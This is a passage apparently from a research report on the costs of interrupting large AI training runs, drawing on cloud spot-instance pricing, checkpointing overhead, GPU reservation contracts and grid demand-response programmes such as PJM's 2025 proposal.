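where F(t) is the share of machines that Google has taken back t hours after launch. The first exponential describes the early losses and the second describes the rush at the end. Their fits put b at about 24 hours and τ₂ at about 0.8 hours, with A between 0.4 and 0.5. If A is 0.5 and τ₁ is one hour, Google takes back 48% of the machines in the first three hours and only another 3% in the next 17. A six-hour job then has a 50% chance of interruption on a new machine but only a 5% chance on a machine that is already three hours old.

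Customers could exploit this pattern. Kadupitiya and colleagues kept machines that had survived the early phase and gave them new jobs, which more than halved the chance that a job would fail compared with methods that ignored a machine's age. They also saved checkpoints often at first and then less often, with the gaps growing from 15 minutes to 128 over a five-hour job on a new machine.

In the group's tests, Google was more likely to reclaim large machines than small ones, perhaps because it could free more capacity by taking a single large machine. Blue Waters, by contrast, excluded large jobs from its interruptible scheme. But the group never launched more than ten machines at once, so its results are a poor guide to a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

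Customers lost relatively little from the early interruptions, because a job that stops in its first hour has done little work. A safety interruption would be more likely to come late in a training run, because a model usually becomes more capable as it trains, which makes tests more likely to find a dangerous ability. By then the developer has spent most of its computing budget. Checkpoints would preserve the work if the run later resumed, but if it never did, the developer could lose nearly everything it had spent.

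### Why sell a worse version of the same machine?

An interruptible machine has the same hardware as an on-demand one, but the provider can take it back while the customer is using it. Cloud companies sell these machines partly to fill idle capacity, which is plentiful because they build for their busiest hours. Kadupitiya and colleagues put average use at around 25% of capacity.

The provider makes its cheaper machines interruptible to separate patient customers from impatient ones, so it can charge them different prices. If it instead cut the price of all its machines until every one was in use, customers who would have paid full price would pay less too.

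Suppose a provider has two spare machines, and running each for a day costs it $10. A bank needs one to value its holdings before the market opens, and a film studio wants one to convert its archive to a new format. They value a day's use as follows:

| Customer | Without interruption | With possible interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $100 | $40 |
| Film studio | $35 | $30 |

If the provider sells only uninterrupted machines, its best price is $100. At that price only the bank buys, and the provider's profit is $90. At $35 both the bank and the studio would buy, but the profit would be only $50.

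Now the provider adds an interruptible version at $30, the most the studio will pay. The bank could buy it too and come out $10 ahead, so the provider has to cut the uninterrupted price to $90 to give the bank the same gain. (At exactly these prices both customers are indifferent, but slightly lower prices would make each prefer the version meant for it.) The provider now makes $100 after running costs, $10 more than before, and the bank also saves $10.

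The spot market is profitable here only because interruption hurts the bank so much. If interruptions were rare and the bank valued the interruptible machine at $80, the provider would have to cut the uninterrupted price to $50 to keep the bank from switching. Its profit would fall to $60, less than it would earn without the cheap version. In this example, the spot market raises the provider's profit only if the bank values an interruptible machine at less than $50.

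### What the models predict

Economists have modelled the same trade-off with many customers, and they disagree about whether the provider gains. *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services* (Abhishek, Kash and Key, 2012) assumes that customers differ in what a job is worth to them and in what waiting costs them. Each can pay a fixed price or bid in a spot market, where those with higher waiting costs bid more. Offering only the fixed price usually earned the provider more than offering both. However, the model assumes that customers lose nothing from the interruption itself, which makes the cheap version more attractive to those who would otherwise pay full price, much as in the example where the bank values the cheap version at $80.

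*Spot Pricing in the Cloud Ecosystem* (2017) reviewed 61 studies and found that only this one favoured fixed prices from the provider's point of view. Amazon dropped compulsory bidding three months later. This only partly supports the model, which favoured selling only at a fixed price, because Amazon kept its discounted interruptible machines.

*Cloud Pricing* (Dierks and Seuken, 2022) assumes that the provider has to keep many machines idle anyway, for example for maintenance or for customers with long-term contracts. Its model also counts the provider's own costs from preemption and the profit it loses when full-price customers switch to spot. The paper derives a condition under which selling the idle machines on a spot market can raise the provider's profit and benefit some customers without harming any. In the two-customer example, only the first of the two sets of values gives such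 an improvement.

Customers may also differ in how much they dislike uncertainty. Hoy, Immorlica and Lucier (2016), in *On-demand or Spot?*, model a large market in which machines are identical and each buyer wants one. The seller announces an on-demand price, and buyers decide whether to take it before anyone knows how many machines will be left over. The seller then auctions the rest. Hoy and colleagues assume that the seller can always supply everyone who buys on demand, and that the on-demand price is higher than the average spot price.

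For any given on-demand price, their model has a single equilibrium, a set of choices that no buyer would want to change alone. In equilibrium, the buyers who most dislike risk pay the on-demand price and the others bid. Compared with an auction alone, offering both options earns the seller at least as much and leaves buyers and seller together at least as well off. It may earn the seller less than on-demand sales alone, but it never leaves more demand unserved at the same on-demand price.

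In their example, if there are 100 customers, fifty value a machine at $10 and have a budget of almost $10 that they lose if they don't spend it. Nearly all the others value a machine at $5, and a handful value one at $20. Four times in five there are enough machines for almost everyone, and the rest of the time there are enough for about half.

- An auction alone earns about $500 on average, because the price is $5 when machines are plentiful and $10 when they are scarce.
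- On-demand sales alone, at $10, also earn about $500.
- Selling both ways earns about $700. The fifty with budgets pay almost $10 to be certain of a machine, and most of the others buy what is left at $5 when machines are plentiful.

The few buyers who value a machine most choose the auction, because they prefer a good chance of paying $5 to the certainty of paying $10. So a valuable job won't always go to the uninterrupted market. But Hoy and colleagues leave out the loss from stopping a long job halfway, which an AI developer would worry about. They also assume that no buyer is large enough to affect the price, but a developer renting tens of thousands of GPUs might be.

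### Paying in advance or after an interruption

A provider can give every interruptible customer the same discount, or it can give a smaller discount and compensate those it interrupts. Blue Waters combined the two for a while. *Discount Schemes for the Preemptible Service of a Cloud Platform* (Chen, Moinzadeh and Tan, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model where customers differ but all have jobs that can survive interruption. In the model, customers' choices determine how many machines are in use, and therefore how likely the provider is to take one back.

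Chen and colleagues find that a uniform discount and compensation for interruptions are equivalent for the provider if it interrupts machines at random and customers care only about their average cost. Suppose a job costs $100 at the list price and has a one-in-five chance of an interruption that would cost its owner $50. With a uniform discount of 30%, the customer pays $70, and an interruption raises the total cost to $120. If the provider instead charges $80 and pays back $50 after an interruption, the customer's total cost is always $80. Under both schemes, the customer's total cost averages $80 and the provider receives $70 on average. Chen and colleagues consider the second scheme fairer because customers who suffer more interruptions get more back.

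The schemes differ when customers dislike risk. In the group's numerical study, the uniform discount was better for the provider when spare capacity was plentiful and stable. Paying after interruptions was better overall when spare capacity was moderate and unpredictable, and its advantage grew as capacity became scarcer and more volatile. A safety interruption would be rare and potentially very costly, which seems to favour paying afterwards, since the payment works like insurance. The comparison is loose, though, because spare capacity is unrelated to whether a training run is dangerous.

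Paying people after an interruption also changes how they behave. Amazon did not charge for the unfinished hour when it took back a machine, which was a small payment of this kind, and Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found a way to exploit it. In early 2010, Amazon's spot prices changed only at certain intervals. A customer who bid exactly the current price 31 minutes after a change had about a one-in-four chance of losing the machine before the hour was up, and would then have had an average of 45 minutes free. Amazon later removed this opportunity by making the timing close to random. Similarly, a developer paid more for a halt than it lost from the halt would have a reason to want its run stopped.

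The payment also affects whoever pays it. A cloud provider that has to compensate each interrupted customer will take a machine back only if it is worth more elsewhere, which is a sensible limit on capacity interruptions. The same pressure could be harmful for safety interruptions, because someone who had to pay millions of dollars for a halt might wait for stronger evidence of danger than they should.

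### Which jobs take the discount

Customers choose which jobs to run on standard machines and which to run on spot. AWS reported in 2009 that BioTeam, a consultancy that worked on protein modelling for Pfizer, sent its "must do" jobs to standard machines and its "nice to do" jobs to spot. If BioTeam's bids were too low to win many machines, it explored fewer possibilities. Google's early customers included Descartes Labs, which processed a petabyte of satellite images in 16 hours on almost 30,000 processors. Image analysis can usually continue after losing one machine, but a synchronous training run has to stop.

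Irwin and colleagues suspect that the size of the discount has little effect on whether customers use spot machines. They think the work of adapting a program to interruption deters more customers than the price does. Customers who have done this work should use spot machines at almost any discount, and the rest can't use them however low the price. AI developers have already done much of the work, so the cost of delay probably matters more to them.

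The discount is therefore a poor measure of what interruption costs the customer. In the example with the bank and the studio, the interruptible machine is 67% cheaper, but the risk of interruption lowers its value to the studio by only $5. The price is low mainly because the studio wouldn't pay a high one. The bank would need a discount of at least $60 to accept the same risk, so the provider offers no more than that to keep the bank from switching.

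A customer who keeps paying full price when spot machines are available would therefore probably lose more from interruption than they would save from the discount. Developers of the largest models tend to train on reserved machines, under long contracts or on their own machines, which suggests that the same is true of them. The inference is weaker for them than for the bank, since they may avoid spot machines only because they can't get thousands of neighbouring GPUs that way, and GPU spot prices are set in a separate market.

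Spot customers also face a different risk from the one in a safety clause. A developer that refuses frequent interruptions at 70% off might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a two-week halt for a much smaller discount. If the halt would cost it $40 million, the expected loss is $400,000, or 0.4% of a $100 million computing bill. But developers who expect no trouble would accept such terms most readily, and their runs may not be the ones that most need to be halted.

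## Interruptible and reserved GPUs for AI training

A large training run stops when it loses a single machine, so whether a developer can use cheap interruptible GPUs depends on how much each stop costs. Engineers can calculate the technical part of that cost fairly well.

### What a stop costs

If interruptions come at random, the share of time that a developer loses to saving checkpoints and repeating work is roughly

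overhead = (time to save ÷ interval) + (interval ÷ (2 × average time between interruptions))

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule, after papers that Young published in 1974 and Daly in 2006:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

Suppose a save takes 1 minute and interruptions come every 3 hours. That rate is realistic, since *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, estimates that GPU failures alone would interrupt a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs about that often. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving takes about 5% of the time and repeating lost work takes another 5%, so the overhead is about 10%, excluding restart time.

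*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured these quantities over 55 days of training on 480 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. In the main phase, a save took about 18 seconds and the run ended abnormally every 56 hours on average, so the best interval by the formula was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes, which by the same formula raised the overhead only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, derived the same rule and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). That interval would be best if, for example, a save took one minute and interruptions came every 19 hours.

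Restarting can take longer than repeating lost work. On the 480-GPU run, loading the checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average. Larger clusters also need time to set up communication between their GPUs, and *FFTrainer* cites a figure of 1,000 seconds for this on 2,048 GPUs. In the three-hour example, a 33-minute restart after every interruption would take up 18% of the time, compared with 10% for saving and lost work together. *SPARe* (2026), a paper about training on more than 100,000 GPUs, gives a different formula for cases where restarts dominate. In the example, that formula lengthens the best checkpoint interval only from 19 minutes to 22, because the interval doesn't affect how long a restart takes.

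Interruptions also become more frequent as a cluster grows. *SPARe* cites measurements in which the time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, for jobs on more than 32. Meta had a failure every three hours on 16,384 GPUs, so if the same scaling held, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 30 minutes. With a one-minute save and a ten-minute restart, that cluster would spend about 40% of its time on new work. Salpekar and colleagues reported a similar 44% for ordinary synchronous training at that size, although their save times may have been different.

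These costs matter for a run that stops repeatedly, but they would be tiny in a single safety halt. On 16,384 GPUs, a 33-minute restart uses about 9,000 GPU-hours, while a two-week halt leaves 5.5 million unused.

### Training on machines that can disappear

Engineers have tried to train models on spot machines anyway, because they are so much cheaper. It gets harder as the number of machines grows. Chakravertty and Ravvan (2026), in *Argus*, give the chance that a job on N machines loses at least one of them in a given period as

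1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

where p is the chance of losing any particular machine. If p is 5%, a job on 16 machines with eight GPUs each has a 56% chance of stopping in each period. Meta's Llama 3 run used the equivalent of 2,048 such machines. To do as well as the small job, it would have needed machines with only a 0.04% chance of disappearing.

The formula assumes that machines are interrupted independently, which is often wrong. *All is Not Lost* (2025) points out that developers rent machines close together to keep communication fast, so a surge in demand at one location could interrupt all of them at once.

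The best-known systems for training on spot machines date from 2022 and 2023. They split the model into a pipeline, in which each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so losing one machine breaks the pipeline. Varuna rearranges the job to fit however many machines remain. Oobleck prepares pipelines of several lengths in advance and switches to one that fits. Bamboo has each machine do some of its neighbour's calculations as well as its own, so it can take over if the neighbour is lost. These extra calculations slow training even when no machines are lost.

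Newer work tries to reduce the overhead of recovering from interruptions. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes AutoHet, a system that trains on a mixture of GPU types. Existing training software saves one file per GPU to a storage server, which is inefficient when the number of GPUs keeps changing. AutoHet saves each layer separately and tracks where the copies are, so machines can fetch layers from each other over links that are typically about ten times faster than the links to storage. *All is Not Lost* does without checkpoints. If a whole stage of the pipeline is lost, its method replaces that stage with an average of the neighbouring ones, so the model loses some of what it has learned but training continues.

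Chakravertty and Ravvan tested how much a warning helps. They ran a small artificial job 80 times and killed it at random, with the average gap between interruptions ranging from 2 minutes to 30. With a two-minute gap, five runs of each method gave these averages:

| When the job saved | Work lost (seconds) | Total time (seconds) | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 202 | 362 | 5 of 5 |
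| After a two-minute warning | 169 | 328 | 5 of 5 |
| At regular intervals | 4 | 159 | 5 of 5 |
| When a program predicted an interruption | 0 | 353 | 1 of 5 |

The warning barely helped because interruptions came about as fast as the warnings did. Regular saving worked well without any warning. The predictive method acted ten minutes ahead, so it moved the job far too often and most runs never finished. In a separate test where it acted a few seconds ahead, it lost no work and finished slightly sooner than regular saving.

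These jobs lasted minutes and saved their checkpoints almost instantly, so the times are weak evidence about a frontier run. Even the cost example in *Argus*, which is only a calculation, involves 128 GPUs, while the Llama 3 run used 16,384. In the example, one interruption loses about $190 for a job that saves every hour and runs on 16 machines costing $12 an hour each. That is the most such a job could lose, and the average would be half as much.

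A patient customer can still save money on spot machines that stop often. CoreWeave charges $64.56 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs, or $22.24 on spot terms, so a spot run is cheaper there unless it takes more than 2.9 times as long. *GoCkpt* cites a cluster of 64 spot instances that had 127 failures in a day, or about one every 11 minutes. If saving its progress took one minute and restarting took five, a job on that cluster would take roughly two and a half times as long as an uninterrupted one. At CoreWeave's prices, the customer would still save about 15%.

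For a developer with a product to launch, the cost of delay can exceed the savings from spot machines. Suppose a 60-day run on 16,384 H100s took 120 days on spot machines, and CoreWeave had that many to spare. The developer would save about $59 million on computing. But if each week of delay cost $20 million, as in the earlier invented example, finishing 60 days late would cost it about $171 million. The discount easily covers repeated work, but it covers only about three weeks of delay.

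### What the sellers offer

Several companies introduced new terms for interruptible GPUs in 2026. CoreWeave added spot machines and a new kind of reservation in March. In September, Together AI's *Introducing preemptible compute* (2026) announced interruptible machines at a flat 50% of the on-demand price. Mithril, which runs a market for GPU time, auctions spot machines much as Amazon did until 2017. It also gives credit to customers who pause a reservation. The table compares these offers with those from Google and Amazon.

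| Product | Saving | Notice | How long the customer keeps the machine | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together preemptible | 50% | Up to 5 minutes | No minimum | It must save itself and stop; replacement machines join when available |
| CoreWeave spot | 64–71% on the main training GPUs | Up to 7 minutes | No minimum | It must save itself and stop; it waits until machines return |
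| Google spot | Up to 91% | Up to 30 seconds to shut down, plus optional notice | No minimum | It stops |
| Mithril spot | Depends on the auction | 5 minutes | Until someone outbids the customer | It stops, but its disks survive and it gets machines again when the price falls |
| Google flex-start | Up to 53% | End date known | Up to 7 days | It runs without preemption |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | None as such; Amazon updates prices regularly | End date known | The booked period | It runs without preemption |
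| Amazon interruptible reservations | None from Amazon | 2 minutes | Until the team that lent the machine wants it back | It stops, with no replacement machine |
| CoreWeave Flex Reservations (preview) | Lower fee while idle | Not needed | The contract term | It runs until the customer stops it |
| Mithril flexible reservations | Credit for paused or returned machines | Not needed | The booked period | It runs until the customer stops it |

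A few minutes' notice may be too short to save a checkpoint of a very large model. Together AI estimates that a full checkpoint of GLM5.3 Flash, which has 321 billion parameters, is about 3.5 terabytes. Saving it would take 22 seconds to 4 minutes, depending on the storage. At the same speeds, a trillion-parameter model would take 1 to 12 minutes, so it might miss a five-minute deadline.

Customers can also waste part of the notice by keeping the default settings. On clusters that run Kubernetes, a common program for managing groups of machines, Together AI gives each job only 30 seconds to shut down unless the customer has asked for the full five minutes. CoreWeave's *Spot Node Pools* describes a similar timeline, in which the job keeps running for two minutes after the warning and then has 30 seconds to shut down, unless its owner has set a longer limit.

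CoreWeave's *Spot Terms of Service* also let the company change the fees and the interruption procedure at any time, and its usual service targets don't apply. That may be acceptable for a job that lasts an afternoon. In a safety clause, the same power would let a provider reduce the discount or shorten the notice after the developer had started a three-month run that it couldn't easily move.

The machines best suited to very large training runs are often unavailable on the spot market. CoreWeave doesn't offer spot terms on its GB200 and GB300 systems, which connect 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one machine. Google Cloud doesn't offer its equivalents, A4X and A4X Max, through either spot or flex-start. Customers can get them by reservation.

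If Amazon finds a fault in a similar machine that a customer has reserved, it tells the customer but generally leaves the job running, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The customer decides when to stop for the repair.

### The discount for commitment

Spot discounts look large partly because sellers measure them against the on-demand price. Large developers rarely pay that price because they can get a discount by committing to a long contract.

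Together AI's *Instant Clusters* listed an H100 at $2.99 an hour, or $2.20 for customers who booked for one week to three months. That 26% discount is about half of what the company now gives customers who accept interruption. Google Cloud offers up to 53% off for commitments and up to 91% off for spot. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, puts CoreWeave's negotiated discounts at up to 60%.

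An outside company estimates that the largest discount CoreWeave gives is 60%. If a customer got that discount on today's list price, it would pay $25.82 an hour for a machine with eight H100s. Switching to spot at $22.24 would save it only another 14%. So for a large developer, the reward for accepting interruption may be closer to 14% than to the advertised 66%. Smaller customers probably pay more than $25.82, so they would save more by switching.

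Rising prices are another reason to commit. Since an earlier CoreWeave price list, *Instance Pricing*, the same H100 machine has gone from $49.24 to $64.56 an hour, an increase of 31%, and a B200 machine from $68.80 to $115.04, an increase of 67%. Amazon's price for booking an H100 machine in Ohio has risen by 32% since March 2025. A developer that gave up its machines during a safety halt to save money might have to pay much more to get them back, or find that someone else had taken them, so it would probably prefer to keep its reservation and pay for idle machines.

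### Paying less for idle machines

Some of the new contracts reduce the cost of reserving machines that sit idle. With CoreWeave's Flex Reservations, customers pay a holding fee around the clock to keep machines available and a usage fee only while they run them. CoreWeave hasn't published the rates, but it presents the plan as a way to avoid paying for peak capacity all the time.

A developer with a Flex Reservation would automatically pay less during a safety halt and would keep its reservation. It would save money overall only if it were halted for long enough. Suppose an ordinary reservation costs $6 per GPU-hour, and a flexible one costs $3 to hold and another $4 to use. The developer then pays $7 per GPU-hour while training and $3 while halted. For a run that needs 90 days of training, the flexible reservation is cheaper only if the halts total more than 30 days. A developer that expected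 at most a two-week halt would choose the ordinary reservation. These prices are invented, but any such plan has to cost more than an ordinary reservation when the GPUs are in constant use, or nobody would buy the ordinary one.

Mithril comes closer to paying customers for a pause. It gives them a credit for reserved machines they pause and a larger one for machines they give up permanently. Mithril's *Flexible Reservations* gives an example with a price of $2.15 per GPU-hour, a pause credit of $0.43 and a return credit of $1.08. In the example, a customer pays about $92,500 to reserve 64 H100s for four weeks and earns back $2,600, or just under 3%, by pausing half of them every weekend.

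If the same customer paused all 64 GPUs for two weeks, it would pay $46,200 for the idle machines and earn about $9,200 in credit, so it would still bear 80% of the cost. The credit is also worth less than cash, because the customer must spend it with Mithril within six months.

Mithril can afford the credit because it resells time on the paused machines through its spot market. Vambenepe says in *Introducing flexible reservations* that this income lets the company include a basic credit at no extra charge. Customers who expect to pause often can pay a higher price for larger credits. This arrangement would suit a safety halt in one respect, since it doesn't matter who uses the machines as long as the dangerous run isn't on them.

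It would be much harder at the scale of a frontier run. If 16,384 GPUs suddenly entered the spot market, the price would probably fall, and Mithril would earn much less from each one. The owner also has the right to restart at any time, which a safety clause would have to suspend until someone had decided that the run could continue.

Insurance could cover idle machines too. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) describes Archera, which insures cloud commitments. The customer commits to more capacity to get a bigger discount. Archera keeps part of the discount as its premium and pays for any capacity the customer doesn't use. It is extending this cover to companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

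A halted training run leaves a commitment unused, so a policy like this could in principle cover the cost. But an insurer would want proof that the halt was necessary, because otherwise a developer whose run was going badly could stop it and claim the money. The sums are also large. At CoreWeave's list price, two weeks of 16,384 idle H100s would cost about $44 million, nearly three times what Archera raised in its latest funding round. Insurers can share big risks with one another, but they would need to estimate how often safety halts happen.

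### Why lenders want steady payments

GPU companies ask for long commitments partly because they have borrowed to buy the machines. Aran Khanna, Archera's chief executive, told Stevens's outlet that customers must commit for two years and pay 25 to 30% in advance to get a B300. He sells protection against such commitments, so he has a reason to make them sound burdensome. But CoreWeave's contracts are even longer, averaging about five years.

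GPUs lose value quickly, so a loan to a GPU company is safe largely because the company's customer has promised to pay. If the company stopped repaying the loan after three years, the lender could take the machines, but newer models would have made them much less valuable.

Suppose a provider borrows $1 billion at 10% interest to build a cluster and repays it over five years. It owes the lender about $21 million a month and spends another $5 million on rent, power and staff. One AI developer rents the whole cluster for $30 million a month, which leaves the provider about $4 million a month.

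If the contract lets the developer stop paying while its run is halted, a one-month halt would leave the provider up to $26 million short, which is more than six months' profit. Lenders often judge a loan by dividing the borrower's yearly income after running costs by its yearly repayments. Here the ratio is normally $300 million to $252 million, or 1.19. It falls to 1.07 with one month's halt in a year and to 0.95 with two, when that income no longer covers the repayments. The lender would probably refuse such a contract or charge much more interest.

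The data centre's landlord is in a similar position. It may have borrowed to build or refit the data centre for a single tenant, so it needs to know that the tenant can pay the rent for years. A provider whose income could stop without warning would be a risky tenant.

The run can still stop. If the developer keeps paying while the GPUs are idle, the lender and the landlord still get their money. CoreWeave and its lenders would then have little reason to object to a safety clause. The developer would have reason to object, because it would pay full price for idle machines and also bear the losses from the delay. A discount from the provider could offset some of this, but it would also reduce the monthly income that supports the loan. In the example, a 10% discount would cost the provider $3 million a month, three-quarters of its profit, even if the run never stopped.

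### Which jobs run on which terms

The sellers' advice depends on the size of a customer's job and how long the customer can wait. Together AI recommends preemptible machines for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), evaluations and training that saves checkpoints. It warns against using them for a multi-day run without checkpoints. Together also runs some of its own research on them to use its spare capacity. CoreWeave suggests spot for experiments, overflow work and systems in which losing one machine doesn't stop the whole job. That last condition rules out ordinary synchronous training unless the customer is willing to restart it repeatedly.

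Mithril says that customers can run training across many machines on spot terms, and its *Spot Bids* shows how a patient customer could save money. In a simulated 48-hour market, a bid of $2.05 an hour would have won a machine 27% of the time, at an average price of $1.99. At that rate, a 12-hour job would take about 44 hours. But for large, planned jobs, such as training that has to run without interruption, Mithril's *Compute overview* directs customers to reservations.

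Google Cloud distinguishes most clearly between jobs of different sizes. It lists flex-start for pre-training small models. Customers with bigger jobs can book up to 80 machines for up to 90 days. For foundation models, it recommends reserving a large block of neighbouring machines, with a discount for customers who commit for a year or more. Assuming eight GPUs per machine, the Llama 3 run would have needed about 25 times the 80-machine limit.

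Even the new flexible contracts are designed mainly for changing inference demand. When CoreWeave (2026) launched its plans, it described training as often predictable and inference as unpredictable, because the number of people using a finished model rises and falls. Flex Reservations help with those swings, but a developer that plans to run its whole cluster day and night for three months has little use for them unless it takes the possibility of a halt seriously.

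The largest training runs use owned or committed machines, so the spot market has never established a price at which their developers would accept interruption. Spot capacity is used for jobs that are small or can wait. The owners of these jobs would lose the least from a safety halt, and the models they train are the least likely to need one.

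## Electricity contracts that let the grid cut off data centres

Electricity companies have offered the owners of whole data centres a deal much like the one on the spot market. The data centre gets a lower bill, a payment or an earlier connection, and in return must cut its electricity use when the grid is short of power. The owners' responses are the closest we have to a large-scale test of what AI operators want in exchange for being interruptible. All these cuts are capacity interruptions, because the grid operator wants the electricity for other customers.

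### How interruptible tariffs work

A grid has to supply as much electricity as its customers are using at every moment. Demand peaks for only a few hours a year, usually on very hot or very cold days, and a power plant built for those hours stands idle the rest of the time. Paying some customers to use less can be cheaper than building the plant. Under an interruptible tariff, the utility charges a customer less all year and may cut its supply when power is short. In a demand-response programme, the customer stays on the normal tariff and receives a payment for promising to reduce its use on request. The terms usually limit the hours of interruption per year and set the notice the utility must give.

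Suppose a cement plant that uses 10 megawatts (MW) accepts up to 100 hours of interruption a year, at 30 minutes' notice, for an annual credit of $60,000 per MW, or $600,000 in total. If the utility uses all 100 hours, the plant gives up 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and earns $600 per MWh. If the utility uses only 10 hours, the plant earns $6,000 per MWh. The plant can't judge the offer without knowing the limit on hours, because its losses grow with each hour of interruption while the credit stays fixed.

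### What a megawatt-hour is worth

Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. The GPU's share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts, so one MWh runs about 700 GPUs for an hour. That computing is worth about $2,100 at $3 per GPU-hour, slightly more than CoreWeave's spot price, and more than $5,600 at CoreWeave's on-demand price. Wholesale electricity usually costs tens of dollars per MWh. An operator that got its electricity free instead of paying $50 per MWh would save only 2.4% of the $2,100.

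Bitcoin miners need much less money than AI operators to justify switching off. If a miner earns $100 from a MWh, it should switch off whenever it can sell the electricity for more than that. Riot Platforms, which mines in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power and demand-response credits for August 2023, more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoin it mined that month. Most of the credits came from reselling electricity that Riot had already bought under a long-term contract. A miner also loses no work by stopping, because each attempt to find a block is independent of the ones before. An AI operator has to save and restart its run. It would want at least $2,100 per MWh to switch off, and wholesale prices rarely get that high.

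But a capacity payment can still be attractive, because the customer receives it all year and may lose only a few hours of computing.

### PJM's offer in 2025

PJM Interconnection runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, serving 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a later year, and customers pay for this through a capacity charge. In August 2025, PJM expected new data centres to come online faster than new power plants. Bresler and Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback*, proposed a service, mainly for new customers of 50 MW or more, in which customers would not pay the capacity charge and PJM would not secure any power plants for them. In a shortage, PJM would tell the local transmission company to open these customers' circuit breakers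 before calling on anyone in a demand-response programme.

At a capacity price of $325 per MW per day, the customer would save $118,625 per MW each year. Bresler and Horger compared this with the fuel cost of backup diesel generators, which they put at $284 per MWh. A data centre could run its generators for 417 hours a year before it used up the saving. If it needed them for only 50 hours, it would keep $104,425 per MW, or about $52 million for a 500 MW site.

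A data centre with generators would never have to stop computing when the grid cut it off. That is fine for the grid operator, who only needs the site to stop drawing power from the grid, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety interruption, which is to stop the computation.

A data centre without generators would lose $2,100 of computing for each MWh cut, so the saving would cover 56 hours of cuts a year, or only 21 hours at CoreWeave's on-demand price. PJM planned to give a projection of the hours but didn't propose a limit, so customers couldn't tell whether the saving would exceed their losses. Even if PJM never cut the supply, they would gain little, because a megawatt used all year runs about $18 million of computing and the saving would be only about 0.6% of that.

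PJM's offer might not have stayed voluntary. In its example, supply falls 5,000 MW short and volunteers cover half of the gap. PJM then assigns the other half to the remaining new large customers in proportion to their size. A buyer who needed more volunteers would normally raise the price, but PJM planned to compel customers instead. The reaction to its proposal is therefore weak evidence of what price would have attracted enough volunteers.

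Utility Dive reported objections from almost every side. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, argued that PJM was exceeding its authority and hadn't given customers enough detail to evaluate the proposal. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, thought data centres that want 99.999% uptime were unlikely to accept power cuts. That standard allows about five minutes of downtime a year, while 50 hours without power would reduce uptime to 99.4%. This objection is weaker for training than for live services, since Meta's Llama 3 training run already stopped about every three hours.

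Monitoring Analytics also warned that interruptions would become much more frequent if PJM added 10,000 MW or more of data centres without matching power plants. The offer could therefore get worse for customers who accepted it early as others joined. Constellation, which owns power plants, objected that PJM would be dictating the terms of retail service, which is legally a matter for the states. Exelon, which owns utilities, said the national reliability standards don't let a grid operator plan routine cuts to one class of customer instead of securing enough supply.

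PJM (2025) told its members in September that it was willing to change the proposal, drop parts of it or adopt someone else's framework. The Data Center Coalition, several governors and Exelon then proposed a joint plan without a compulsory backstop. Joint Consumer Advocates (2025) disagreed with leaving out the backstop, fearing that blackouts would otherwise hit households at the same time as data centres.

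### Google's agreements with utilities

Google has voluntarily accepted interruption. It reduced its demand during three grid emergencies in Omaha in 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Google expands demand response to target machine learning workloads*. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, its first to cover machine-learning work. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* also lists agreements with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Particle.news' *Google Builds 1-Gigawatt Demand-Response Cushion Into U.S. Utility Contracts* puts the total demand response in Google's US utility contracts at up to 1,000 MW.

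Under these agreements, Google limits or delays part of its machine-learning work, so it can presumably choose which jobs to slow and protect its most valuable training run. PJM's proposal would instead have cut off the whole site by opening a breaker.

The price Google agreed to isn't public, and Bisnow notes that the company gave few details of the financial terms. Google may also be a poor guide to other operators. A US Department of Energy report had found no other American data centre that adjusted its work to the state of the grid, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*. Google can also slow its own jobs in its own buildings, whereas a company that rents out GPUs would need its customers' consent.

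In PJM's region, Google is also paying for flexibility from other electricity users. T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* describes a three-year agreement under which Voltus will use Google's money to assemble up to 100 MW of capacity from homes and local businesses. This makes sense if a household would give up a MWh for less than the $2,100 that Google would lose by doing so. It makes no difference to the grid who cuts back, but a safety interruption is meant to stop a particular developer, so that developer couldn't pay someone else to stop instead.

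### A trial in Phoenix

An operator can reduce a training run's power use without stopping it. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) lists several ways, including lowering the power limit on each GPU, pausing less important jobs and giving a job fewer GPUs. The operator can also suspend a run at a checkpoint. In a synchronous run, the operator would need to slow all the GPUs about equally to avoid waste.

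Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centres' power use, tested power reductions on 256 A100 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports the results. The company consulted two local utilities and set a target of cutting power by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The cluster had 15 minutes to reduce its power and 15 minutes to return to normal, and it wasn't allowed to exceed its level before the cut to catch up afterwards. The team also simulated a response to an emergency in August 2020, when California's grid operator had to call for cuts during extreme weather.

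The cluster met both targets, and the jobs slowed by no more than their performance limits allowed. But the trial was small. A 50 MW site, the smallest that PJM's proposal normally covered, could run about 36,000 H100s, or 140 times as many GPUs as the trial used. Emerald AI also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the trial is good evidence that operators can make short, partial cuts without stopping everything.

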